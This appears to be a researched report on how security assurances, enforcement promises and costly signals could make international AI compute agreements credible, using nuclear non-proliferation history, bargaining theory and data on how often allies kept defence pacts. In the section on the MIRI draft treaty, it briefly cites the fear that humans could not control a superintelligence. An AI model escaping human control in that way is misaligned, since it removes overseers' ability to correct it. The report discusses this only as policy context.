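# Making Security Assurances Credible in AI Compute and Non-Proliferation Agreements

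## What security assurances are and why AI compute agreements would need them

A security assurance is a promise one state makes about another state's safety. Governments have used such promises mostly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that agrees never to build nuclear weapons, or gives up the ones it has, loses a possible means of defending itself. Before it agrees, it usually wants to know what will happen if someone attacks it, or if a rival signs the same agreement and then cheats.

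Researchers have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence, which would cap the computing power that states and companies may use to build the most advanced systems. As of December 2026, no binding agreement of this kind between states is known to exist. If the United States and China ever negotiate one, each will be giving up a possible military and economic lead, and each will want to know the same things.

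### Kinds of promise

Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, defines assurances as attempts to convince another state that the sender will not harm that state's security or allow others to harm it. The definition covers both negative and positive assurances. A negative assurance is a promise not to attack or coerce. The standard example is a nuclear-armed state's pledge not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none (NTI, *Proposed Internationally Legally Binding Negative Security Assurances*). A positive assurance is a promise to help, such as a nuclear-armed state's pledge to aid a non-nuclear state that is attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons.

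An enforcement promise is a commitment to penalise a state that breaks an agreement. It is directed both at states that might cheat and at complying states that want to know cheating will be penalised. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes barring states without a certified system for regulating advanced AI from importing advanced chips. Exporting states would in effect be promising to cut off chip supplies to any state that dropped out of the arrangement.

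Enforcement promises and negative assurances depend on each other. Knopf traces the point to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes the unspoken half, "And if you stop I won't." Even a credible threat can fail against a government that expects sanctions or sabotage whatever it does with its data centres, because that government gains nothing by respecting a limit on them.

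A security guarantee is stronger than an assurance. It commits the guarantor (the state giving the promise) to help defend the protected state, normally in a binding treaty. The usual model is Article 5 of the NATO treaty, and Brookings' *One more time on avoiding a new Cold War* applies that standard, describing a guarantee as a commitment to use US military force. When Ukraine asked for guarantees before giving up the nuclear weapons on its soil, the United States and Britain offered only "assurances" in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum. According to Stanford CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, they did so because "guarantees" implied a commitment to use military force.

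Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* limits assurances to promises not to do something and treats any promise to act as a guarantee. This definition excludes positive assurances, which non-nuclear states have been requesting under that name for decades. It also does not quite fit the Budapest Memorandum, in which Washington and London promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council. It is more useful to call a promise a guarantee only if it commits the guarantor to fight.

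### The nuclear bargain

Most AI proposals borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). These states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them. Every other party undertakes not to make or acquire them, and accepts monitoring of its nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how, and obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race. A party may leave on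 three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not commit any party to defend another state or to refrain from a nuclear attack on it, so states had to get such assurances elsewhere or go without. West Germany, Italy and Japan all had the technical base for a weapons programme, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes US alliance commitments as essential to their acceptance of non-nuclear status. India had no such ally. In early 1968 it sent a delegation to the capitals of the nuclear powers to ask for explicit guarantees against a Chinese nuclear threat. The nuclear powers refused, which was part of the reason India stayed out of the treaty.

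Countries outside both Cold War alliances were in India's position. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, their negotiators wanted negative and positive assurances written into the NPT or a companion treaty. They saw this as a matter of fairness as well as safety. The Arms Control Association's *Negative Security Assurances After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* quotes George Bunn, one of the treaty's American negotiators, who wrote that non-nuclear states saw assurances as a major requirement for balancing their obligations against those of the nuclear powers. The nuclear powers later gave pledges, though Knopf notes that these were not always as strong as the recipients wanted.

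It is less certain than the diplomacy suggests how much assurances affected decisions about the bomb. In 2010 Knopf knew of only one earlier empirical study of whether NPT-related assurances work, and he thought assurances were perhaps the least studied tool states use to influence one another. The German and Indian cases fit the idea that protection encourages restraint, but they are only two cases, and the German one involved a full alliance, which few states can get.

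### What an AI compute agreement would restrict

"Compute" is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A system acquires its abilities during training, when specialised chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the system's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The size of a training run can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the later GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold increase.

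In an AI compute agreement, states limit, track or attach conditions to chips and training runs. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is severe, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly four times that much compute and GPT-4 about twenty times. Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips into a monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary*, 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and are about what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

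Other proposals are milder. Belfield would make access to chips conditional on following safety rules, without halting progress. His proposal starts from a threshold a hundred times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP, which had become a common trigger for extra scrutiny by 2024.

The MIRI draft is aimed at superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, which would match humans at those tasks. Their main fear is that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government might instead fear that a rival would control it and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the rival could impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so. That government would have reason to ask for security assurances even if it thought the risk of losing control of AI was exaggerated.

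Chips are the usual point of control because they are physical objects, whereas software is easy to copy and hard to count. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, and few firms can make these chips. According to MIRI, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC uses. Belfield compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have between one and three manufacturers, with the nuclear trade, where each of the sensitive goods on the export-control list has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

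The comparison with uranium weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a little under three years of progress would let a developer match a model of GPT-4's size without crossing the 10²⁴ threshold. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which is much harder to track than chips. A state considering such an agreement has to judge whether the promises it receives will still cover the danger a few years later, when cheating may take far less hardware.

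### Who would need promises from whom

The United States and China are the obvious first pair to need such assurances. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the United States would want to know what happens if China uses a joint pause to overtake it. China's concern could be more urgent. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China, fearing what comes next, threatens war. The two governments settle on a lopsided deal in which China checks that American development is moving slowly and perhaps receives older models or a share of the economic gains. China would then need to believe that the United States will not resume the race after the crisis, and the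 United States would need to believe that slowing down has removed the threat of attack.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could lower the risk of a preventive attack by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This is a negative assurance applied to AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls similar promises "sovereignty guarantees", such as a pledge not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. In diplomatic terms that pledge is an assurance rather than a guarantee, because it commits no one to fight. It also has a serious gap, because a lagging state that accepts it lets the leader keep advancing in everything else, and may be too far behind to object by the time some unforeseen technology arrives. The United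 States and China have few assurances of this kind so far. Their leaders reportedly agreed in November 2026 that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks.

States without advanced AI of their own would need promises from the great powers. Most of them would be renouncing something they do not yet have, as most non-nuclear members of the NPT did, and they seem to want access in exchange. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a workshop in June 2026, raises the possibility that the United States could offer assured access to the best models in return for safety and security commitments. It also warns that other countries often do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner. When Washington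 blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch". Chatham House thinks the most coherent course for many of these countries is to align fully with one of the two superpowers in exchange for guaranteed access and security. West Germany and Japan came to accept the NPT in roughly this way. A country that will not choose a side would be in about the same position as India in 1968, without a guarantee from either superpower.

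Chip suppliers and their buyers have a narrower problem, because a country that builds its industry around imported chips depends on the supplier to keep selling them. In 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip to China and later reversed course. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* treats the episode as a warning to other buyers. In November 2026 Washington tightened its limits again. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the most advanced chip China can now buy is the H200, a second-tier NVIDIA chip that requires a licence. An agreement that rewarded compliance with chips would have to persuade buyers that the supplier would not change the terms again for unrelated reasons.

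The suppliers have begun to organise among themselves. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The signatories say they will work together against theft, smuggling and economic coercion.

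Parties to an agreement would also need promises from each other about everyone outside it. Scher and colleagues expect that a pause confined to the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. No government will give up a lead just to hand it to a third country. MIRI argues in response that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter and detect development elsewhere. This control would give the coalition the means to act, but its members would still have to be willing to do so. The MIRI draft requires little on that point, since a member need only "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against outsiders.

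Much of the technical work on AI agreements deals with verification, or checking whether states are complying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that major states will not restrain themselves without "credible assurances" that competitors are doing the same, and proposes mechanisms built into AI chips to supply them. Assurances in that sense are evidence about a rival's conduct. Security assurances and enforcement promises instead concern how other states respond if verification shows that a state has cheated.

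States would need such promises even with good inspection, because a state can break an agreement openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent a government from announcing that it would no longer follow the limits and then starting a large training run. The time others would have to react depends on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to reach the forbidden capability once it stops complying. They think breakout might take a decade or more if an agreement destroyed existing chips and dismantled the industry that makes them. Their own draft leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI, and they concede that a defector might then move quickly. States would have so little time to organise a response that they would need to judge before signing whether the others would act.

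## Why a promise to act later is doubted, and what makes it believable

A government can easily promise to defend another country or punish a state that breaks a treaty, and it hopes the promise will deter attacks and cheating so that it never has to act. If someone attacks or cheats anyway, the government has to decide again whether to act. By then, acting can no longer prevent the attack or violation, and the losses from fighting are no longer hypothetical. Other governments can foresee this when the promise is made, so they may doubt it long before anyone tests it.

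### The guarantor's choice after an attack

Let V be the value to the guarantor of saving the protected state, allowing for the chance that the effort fails. Let C be the cost it expects from acting, in lives, money and the risk of a wider war. Let R be what it would lose by breaking its word, such as the trust of its other allies or the support of its voters. A guarantor that acts ends up with V − C, and one that stays out ends up with −R. It therefore keeps its promise when

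V + R ≥ C.

Suppose a guarantor values saving an ally at 30 and its own losses from a war at 100, in arbitrary units. Without a promise, it would stay out, because fighting would leave it 70 worse off. With a promise, it would fight only if breaking the promise would harm it by at least 70.

Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that no one doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. For California, V is so large that R hardly matters. For France, V is smaller, so the promise's credibility depends more on R. Schelling proposes the national border as a dividing line, "a very tentative one", between threats that others believe without anyone stating them and threats that a government has to work to make believable.

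Nuclear weapons made the problem worse by raising C. In 1954 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which even minor aggression against an American ally could bring a general nuclear war. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that Schelling and others objected that the policy would leave Washington to choose between suicide and surrender. If the Soviet Union expected Washington to surrender an ally's territory, the threat would no longer deter it.

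The inequality also applies to a promise to punish cheating, although V is harder to determine in that case. Sanctions on a state that has already built a forbidden weapon do not remove the weapon. Schelling says that reprisals in general cannot undo the deed, but can leave the offender with a net loss and so reduce the temptation next time. Much of the benefit of punishing therefore comes later and goes to every state that relies on the agreement, while the punishing state bears the costs immediately.

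### What the challenger has to believe

Now take the side of the challenger, a state that is thinking of attacking or cheating. It gains G if nobody punishes it and loses L if someone does. If it puts the probability of punishment at p, it can expect (1 − p)G − pL. Counting the result of doing nothing as zero, it holds back when this sum is zero or less, which rearranges to

p ≥ G / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or a 0.20 chance of punishment, so even a rather doubtful promise is enough. If the gain rises to 400 and the penalty stays at 40, the threshold becomes 400/440, or about 0.91. The guarantor's army and sanctions have not changed, but it now has to convince the challenger that it is nearly certain to use them. To bring the threshold back to 0.20, it would have to raise the penalty to 1,600. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage from cheating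 on an AI compute agreement would be much closer to the 0.91 case.

L is net of whatever the challenger manages to keep. If the challenger would still come out ahead after being punished, no probability of punishment is high enough to deter it. The calculation also assumes that the challenger is indifferent to risk, but a leader desperate to stay in office may gamble at worse odds.

The challenger cannot observe the guarantor's V, R and C, so its estimate of p is largely a guess about whether V + R will exceed C when the guarantor has to decide whether to act. The guarantor can therefore raise p by raising V or R, by lowering C, or by giving the challenger evidence that V + R already exceeds C.

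### Signals that cost something

A guarantor that is bluffing will make the same speeches as one that means to fight, so the speeches are weak evidence of its intentions. A signal is more informative if it has drawbacks that a bluffer would be unwilling to accept. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send such a signal.

Leaders can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they suffer if they fail to follow through. The standard example is a public pledge to defend an ally. If no attack comes, the leader loses nothing, but a leader who backs down after an attack has to answer to voters and colleagues at home. This changes the guarantor's incentives by raising R, though researchers disagree about how large the penalty is in practice.

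Leaders can also sink costs by spending money now that they cannot recover whatever happens, as in Fearon's example of mobilising troops. A pure sunk cost only shows that the guarantor cares enough to pay. It does not change V, R or C, so it does not affect the guarantor's later choice.

Mobilising troops sinks costs, but it also ties a leader's hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that it improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive later. Leaders do not bluff in models with only one of these effects, but they can in Slantchev's model, which has both, so a rival that sees an army mobilise still cannot be sure that the threat is real.

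Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these properties gives four kinds of signal, which Patell and Guest apply to promises of restraint with AI.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Does it depend on keeping the promise? | Example | Effect on the guarantor's later choice |
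|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a nuclear base abroad | None, but it reveals commitment |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Running the base year after year | None if payment is truly fixed, but it reveals commitment |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the cost falls only on a guarantor that backs down | A public pledge to defend an ally | Raises R |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, a guarantor that follows through recovers some of it | Bomb shelters for civilians | Lowers the remaining C |

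Quek estimates that keeping about 20 American warheads at a NATO base costs around $260 million a year, compared with $384 million in total for the special facilities needed to hold nuclear weapons at existing airbases in Europe. The yearly figure is based on the average projected cost per warhead across the whole US arsenal. It probably overstates the signal, since the United States would pay much of it even if it kept the same warheads at home.

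Installment costs are also weaker than sunk costs in one way, because a government can stop paying them. Some installments are hard to escape, for instance when dismantling a base would cost more than maintaining it. Otherwise, Quek acknowledges, the sender may also need to tie its hands. A promise to keep paying is itself a promise to act later, so allies can doubt it for the same reasons.

Unlike the other signals, reducible costs lighten the burden of carrying out the promised action. Shelters are expensive and largely wasted if there is no war, but they save lives if there is one, so a government that has built them has less to fear from fighting. Buying weapons early has a similar effect, since the government will not have to pay for them again if war comes.

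Quek finds such signals in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy announced that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo Bay. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, received the report shortly before writing to propose a settlement. Around the same time, he learned that US forces were on high alert and that an American journalist had told Soviet agents an invasion was close, so nobody can say how much the hospital report mattered.

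To test whether people respond to these differences, Quek ran online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one of the four signals, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than a cost of 0, but a cost of 10 was much more convincing. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even at a cost of 2.

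These results show how ordinary people reacted to an invented dispute, and a foreign ministry may judge a rival it has dealt with for decades differently. The reducible-cost signal was also unusually generous, since X recovered everything it had paid if it followed through. Still, the weak effect of small costs suggests that token gestures may achieve little. An earlier experiment by Quek gave less support to sunk costs in general. Players assigned high resolve sank costs more often, but their opponents were no more likely to give way.

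Fearon thought that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands to sinking costs, even though this locks them in and raises the risk of war. Schelling went further and praised the general who burns the bridge behind his own army. An enemy who sees that the army cannot retreat no longer has to wonder whether it would prefer to. In Schelling's view, deterrence usually failed because an adversary believed Washington had left itself a way to avoid acting.

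Reiter argues that governments seldom tie their own hands. They worry about being unable to avoid what he calls "the wrong war", so they keep their options open even when this makes their promises less convincing. They prefer sinking costs, which leaves them free to stay out of a war. The most extreme way to tie hands would be a machine that launched a nuclear war automatically, like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*. According to Reiter, even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which many people describe as such a machine, did not give computers the ability to start a war.

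Reiter thinks governments avoid some of these ways of tying their hands because they would work. If he is right, rivals and allies usually have to judge a promise by signals that reveal something about the guarantor's current intentions but leave it free to change its mind.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

The calculation of the challenger's threshold assumed that a state would not be harmed if it held back. Schelling's threat "One more step and I shoot" includes the same assurance, unspoken, that the person won't be shot if they stop. The challenger may not believe that assurance.

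The same arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that the challenger will suffer the loss L even if it complies. Complying is now worth −qL instead of zero, and the threshold rises to

p ≥ (G + qL) / (G + L).

In the easy case, with G = 10 and L = 40, a challenger that trusted the other side not to punish good behaviour would hold back if misbehaviour carried at least a 0.20 chance of punishment. If it thinks there is an even chance of punishment despite good behaviour (q = 0.5), the threshold rises to 0.60. As q approaches 1, so does the threshold, and the threat stops giving the challenger any reason to comply. Schelling observes that a threat can even encourage an attack, because a government that expects to be attacked in any case has more reason to strike first.

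Schelling separates deterrence, which aims to stop a state from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make it do something or stop what it is already doing. Assurances are easier to give with deterrence, because every day that the adversary stays back and nobody shoots is evidence that staying back is safe. Compellence builds up no such record, so a state told "move back a mile or I shoot" has to trust that a demand for a second mile will not follow. It may have little evidence for this except the other side's past conduct.

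The problem is harder when a state must comply for years. Schelling thought that if a state must stop an activity and never resume it, the side making the threat needs to hold a pledge or hostages, or be able to repeat the threat. The complying state needs protection too, because a government that shuts down a weapons programme to end sanctions may give up its leverage before it finds out whether the sanctions will end.

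A government that needs to both threaten and reassure the same rival may also find that each message undermines the other. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes reassurance as an attempt to show that two states' goals are compatible. In coercive bargaining, states exaggerate how far apart their goals are to get a better deal. Tough talk that makes the threat of sanctions believable can also persuade a complying state that the sanctions will continue whatever it does.

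### When power is about to shift

A state may have good reason to doubt an agreement even when it knows the other side's aims and capabilities perfectly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, made this argument against the view that wars result mainly from poor information. War destroys things, so there is always some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. If they understand each other's strength, they should be able to find that division. Powell argues that they may find it and still be unable to rely on it, because one of them will soon be strong enough to demand more.

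Suppose two states have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of everything at stake. If they fight now, each can expect 0.45 of the total, which is half of the remaining 0.9. Next year, one state's chance of winning will rise to 70 per cent. This rising state could then expect 0.63 from a war, so it will accept no less in negotiations, leaving the declining state with at most 0.37. To avoid being attacked now, the rising state would promise to keep to an even split, but it cannot bind itself to that promise and will be better off breaking it next year. Even if the rising state handed over everything for a year, the declining state would do better to fight at once, provided it cared enough about the years after that.

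In Powell's model, when both states value the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the coming shift in the probability of victory and d is the share of the total that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough to defeat the bargain. If war would destroy half of everything, no shift is large enough. This should make the argument weaker between nuclear powers, at least for all-out war, although a declining state might still try something more limited, such as sabotage.

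Inspectors cannot solve this problem, because neither side is mistaken about anything. Powell thinks better information can sometimes bring war closer. In the 1930s, for example, Britain made a series of concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted. As his aims became clearer, British leaders became more convinced that they could not accommodate him.

Powell shows that two other situations have the same structure. In one, striking first brings a large advantage, so a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike. In the other, states bargain over a source of military power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, and conceding it weakens a state in every later negotiation. Giving up a weapon is a concession of this kind. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which states can make a long series of such concessions without war, as long as each one shifts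 the balance of power only slightly. In Powell's own model, the balance can jump suddenly, and a jump guarantees war only if it is fairly large, at least d/(1 − d). Disarming in stages may therefore be safer than giving up everything at once.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state does not agree to become less powerful. States have done this by creating demilitarised zones and abandoning weapons programmes. Chadefaux argues that shifts in power should not lead to war if states know each other's capabilities and can negotiate over power itself. This is encouraging for arms agreements, which are negotiations over power, but much depends on breakout time. If a state can send troops back into a demilitarised zone overnight, its promise to keep them out does little to solve Powell's problem. An agreement with a breakout time of years relies less on such promises.

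### Why guarantors keep their promises vague

Guarantors hold back from making their promises as firm as they could because a firm promise also creates dangers for them. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes how allies fear both abandonment, when an ally fails to come to their aid, and entrapment, when an ally pulls them into a war over interests they do not share. The more a guarantor does to calm its ally's fear of abandonment, the more it risks entrapment.

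A protected state can sometimes commit its guarantor to defend it without the guarantor's consent. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, who led the Nationalist government on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so they would have had to fight if attacked. Schelling called this a shrewd move for Chiang, because he thought an attack would probably have left the United States no choice but to help them.

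Rubin (2026) argues that a state can justifiably break its promise to defend an ally if it reasonably believes that entrapment is likely and imminent and it has no way to reduce the risk. Even if this argument is ethically sound, the protected state has to worry that its guarantor will judge the danger of entrapment differently when the attack comes.

A commitment to help can also embolden the protected state to take actions that risk conflict with its adversary, which makes it more likely that the guarantor will have to intervene, as Trager notes in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*. Economists call this moral hazard, by analogy with people who take less care of property once they have insured it. Trager adds that this danger can make a statement of support believable even if the government spends nothing on it and stakes no reputation, because a government that did not intend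 to fight would have good reason to avoid encouraging its ally to take risks.

States can instead promise less, or promise it less clearly. *Constructing International Security* (Benson 2012) counts 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to an ally. Only 74 promised to defend the ally unconditionally. Another 139 promised help only if a state outside the alliance started the conflict, and 46 were ambiguous, with no automatic duty to intervene. Reiter has a stricter standard for what counts as binding, and finds that every alliance since 1945 has contained language that lets its members stay out of a war without violating the treaty.

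A vague promise can restrain both the challenger and the protected state if they need different levels of confidence before they act. Suppose the protected state will pick a fight only if it thinks help is at least 60 per cent likely, while the challenger will hold back if it thinks punishment is at least 20 per cent likely. If both read the promise as a 40 per cent chance of intervention, the protected state won't pick a fight and the challenger will hold back.

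A protected state and its challenger may read a vague promise differently. If the protected state expects help and the challenger expects none, the promise can encourage both of them to take risks. In July 1914 Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, would not promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral, and he gave France and Russia no guarantee beyond their existing loose understandings with Britain. Benson's opening chapter, *Understanding the Design of Security Commitments*, reports that many scholars blame Grey's strategy for failing to prevent an avoidable escalation, and perhaps for leading both sides to act on mistaken ideas about what Britain would do.

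Vagueness also stops working when the prize is large. A challenger with a threshold of 0.91 will hold back only if it thinks punishment is almost certain, but a protected state that shares this belief may provoke a fight. The guarantor can try to avoid this with a conditional promise that makes help nearly certain after an unprovoked attack but rules it out if the protected state starts the war. Benson finds that the choice of commitment depends partly on how well the guarantor can observe the hostilities that lead to war. A conditional promise is of little use if nobody can establish who started the fighting. A promise to punish violations of an arms agreement has the same weakness if the members cannot establish who broke the terms first.

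## How often states have kept their promises to fight

A government judging whether a guarantor will fight can start with how often guarantors have fought in the past. Political scientists have made several estimates since 1980. These range from about a quarter of the time to about three quarters, largely because the researchers counted different things.

### The main counts

For each count, researchers take every country in a war, look for treaties that obliged other countries to act, and check whether those countries did. A war that triggers several treaties counts as several tests, as Storm (2023) explains in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

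Sabrosky (1980) found that states joined their allies in war in 27 per cent of cases between 1816 and 1965. Siverson and King (1980) put the figure at 23 per cent.

These results were hard to reconcile with the trouble governments take over alliances, so Leeds, Long and Mitchell re-examined the treaties in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000). Many applied only to a war against a particular enemy or in a particular region, and many did not require anyone to fight. They counted a promise as kept if an ally fought alongside its partner or stayed neutral as promised, or if it fought alongside its partner after promising only neutrality. They counted it as broken if the ally fought against its partner or withheld promised help. On this basis, states kept their promises 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1945.

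Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied the same approach to data up to 2003, and the rate fell to 50 per cent. For defence pacts, which come closest to a security guarantee, it was 41 per cent, or 42 of 102 tests. Storm's breakdown of their data implies that allies kept 36 of the 59 defence promises tested before 1945 but only 6 of the 43 tested from 1945 on. The Cato Institute's *Uncle Sucker*, which argues that American alliances cost the United States too much, cites a similar drop, from 66 per cent before the Second World War to 22 per cent after.

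The newest estimate is higher. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, found that over two hundred years, members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war. They too found lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members.

| Count | Period | Promises included | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | All kinds of alliance | 27% |
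| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Promises to fight, stay neutral or not attack, where the treaty's terms applied | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Much the same | 50% (defence pacts 41%) |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Alliances invoked by war | About two-thirds |

### What counts as a broken promise

Reading the treaties matters because an ally that stays out of a war may have owed nothing. The United States belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization along with Pakistan, but the treaty limited the American duty to cases of communist aggression. When Pakistan and India went to war in 1971, Storm notes, that treaty did not oblige Washington to help. (A separate agreement with Pakistan from 1959 did.)

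The 74.5 per cent figure is probably too high for security guarantees, because it includes promises to stay neutral and promises not to attack, which a state can keep without fighting.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's figure may understate how often states kept their promises, because they count an ally as having joined a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. They list the American promise to Taiwan as violated, but Storm shows how the United States helped Taiwan in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. Between 23 August and 6 October, China fired about 475,000 shells at Quemoy and its neighbouring islands, where Chiang Kai-shek had placed a large part of his army. The United States supplied heavy guns and air-to-air missiles, escorted supply boats, planned for nuclear strikes on the mainland and landed howitzers on Quemoy that could fire nuclear shells.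 China failed to cut off the islands and declared a ceasefire.

Other entries in their list for the years after 1945 are odd for different reasons. A 1961 clash over a French base at Bizerte, Tunisia, counts as three violations because former French colonies such as Gabon and Madagascar did not come to France's aid. The Football War of 1969, between El Salvador and Honduras, counts against the United States twice, under two treaties that committed it to defend both sides. The pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States is listed as broken in the Korean War because the source for the list did not record New Zealand as a participant. A later version of that source does, so the pact would count as kept.

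Chiba and colleagues attribute their low figure for multilateral alliances after 1945 to a small number of closely related cases. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's list, seven violations are of the Arab League's pact. But excluding that pact raises the post-1945 rate only from about 14 per cent to about 17 per cent, so it cannot explain most of the drop in that list.

The same list records the United States as breaking its word in all five cases in which, by Storm's reading, an ally was entitled to its help. Two of the five are the Football War entries, and a third is the crisis of 1958. The five cases offer little evidence that an American guarantee is reliable, though they do not show that it is worthless.

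### Promises that nobody tests

All of these counts leave out alliances that no one attacked. An attacker who thinks a guarantor will fight has good reason to look for another victim. Long's *A Winning Proposition?* traces this argument to Alastair Smith's 1995 model, in which almost all alliances are reliable but attackers single out the unreliable ones.

Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 50 of them the guarantor is firm and would fight nine times out of ten. In the other 50 it is weak and would fight three times out of ten. The average reliability is 60 per cent. Challengers can partly tell the difference, so they attack 10 of the firm alliances and 30 of the weak ones. Each group of guarantors fights 9 times, so a researcher who looks only at the wars finds 18 promises kept out of 40, or 45 per cent.

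Now suppose the firm guarantors acquire nuclear weapons and challengers stop attacking their allies. The researcher sees only the 30 attacks on weak alliances and finds a rate of 30 per cent. The measured rate has fallen because the firm guarantees now deter more attacks.

Something like this may have happened after 1945. Storm calculates that war tested 53 per cent of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 per cent of those active from then until 2003. The tested alliances include 5 of the 19 American ones, none of them with European states. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which do not count because the attacker was not a state. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann suggest that nuclear deterrence may explain why their data include so few major powers.

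An untested guarantee is not necessarily a firm one, because some have gone untested only because nobody wanted to attack the protected state. Storm cites work by Kuo showing that alliances that avoid war tend to have more democratic members that trade more with each other, and both of these usually go with less conflict. Nieman and Gibler similarly argue that democracies seem to be better allies only because they are in peaceful neighbourhoods, where they rarely have to act on their promises.

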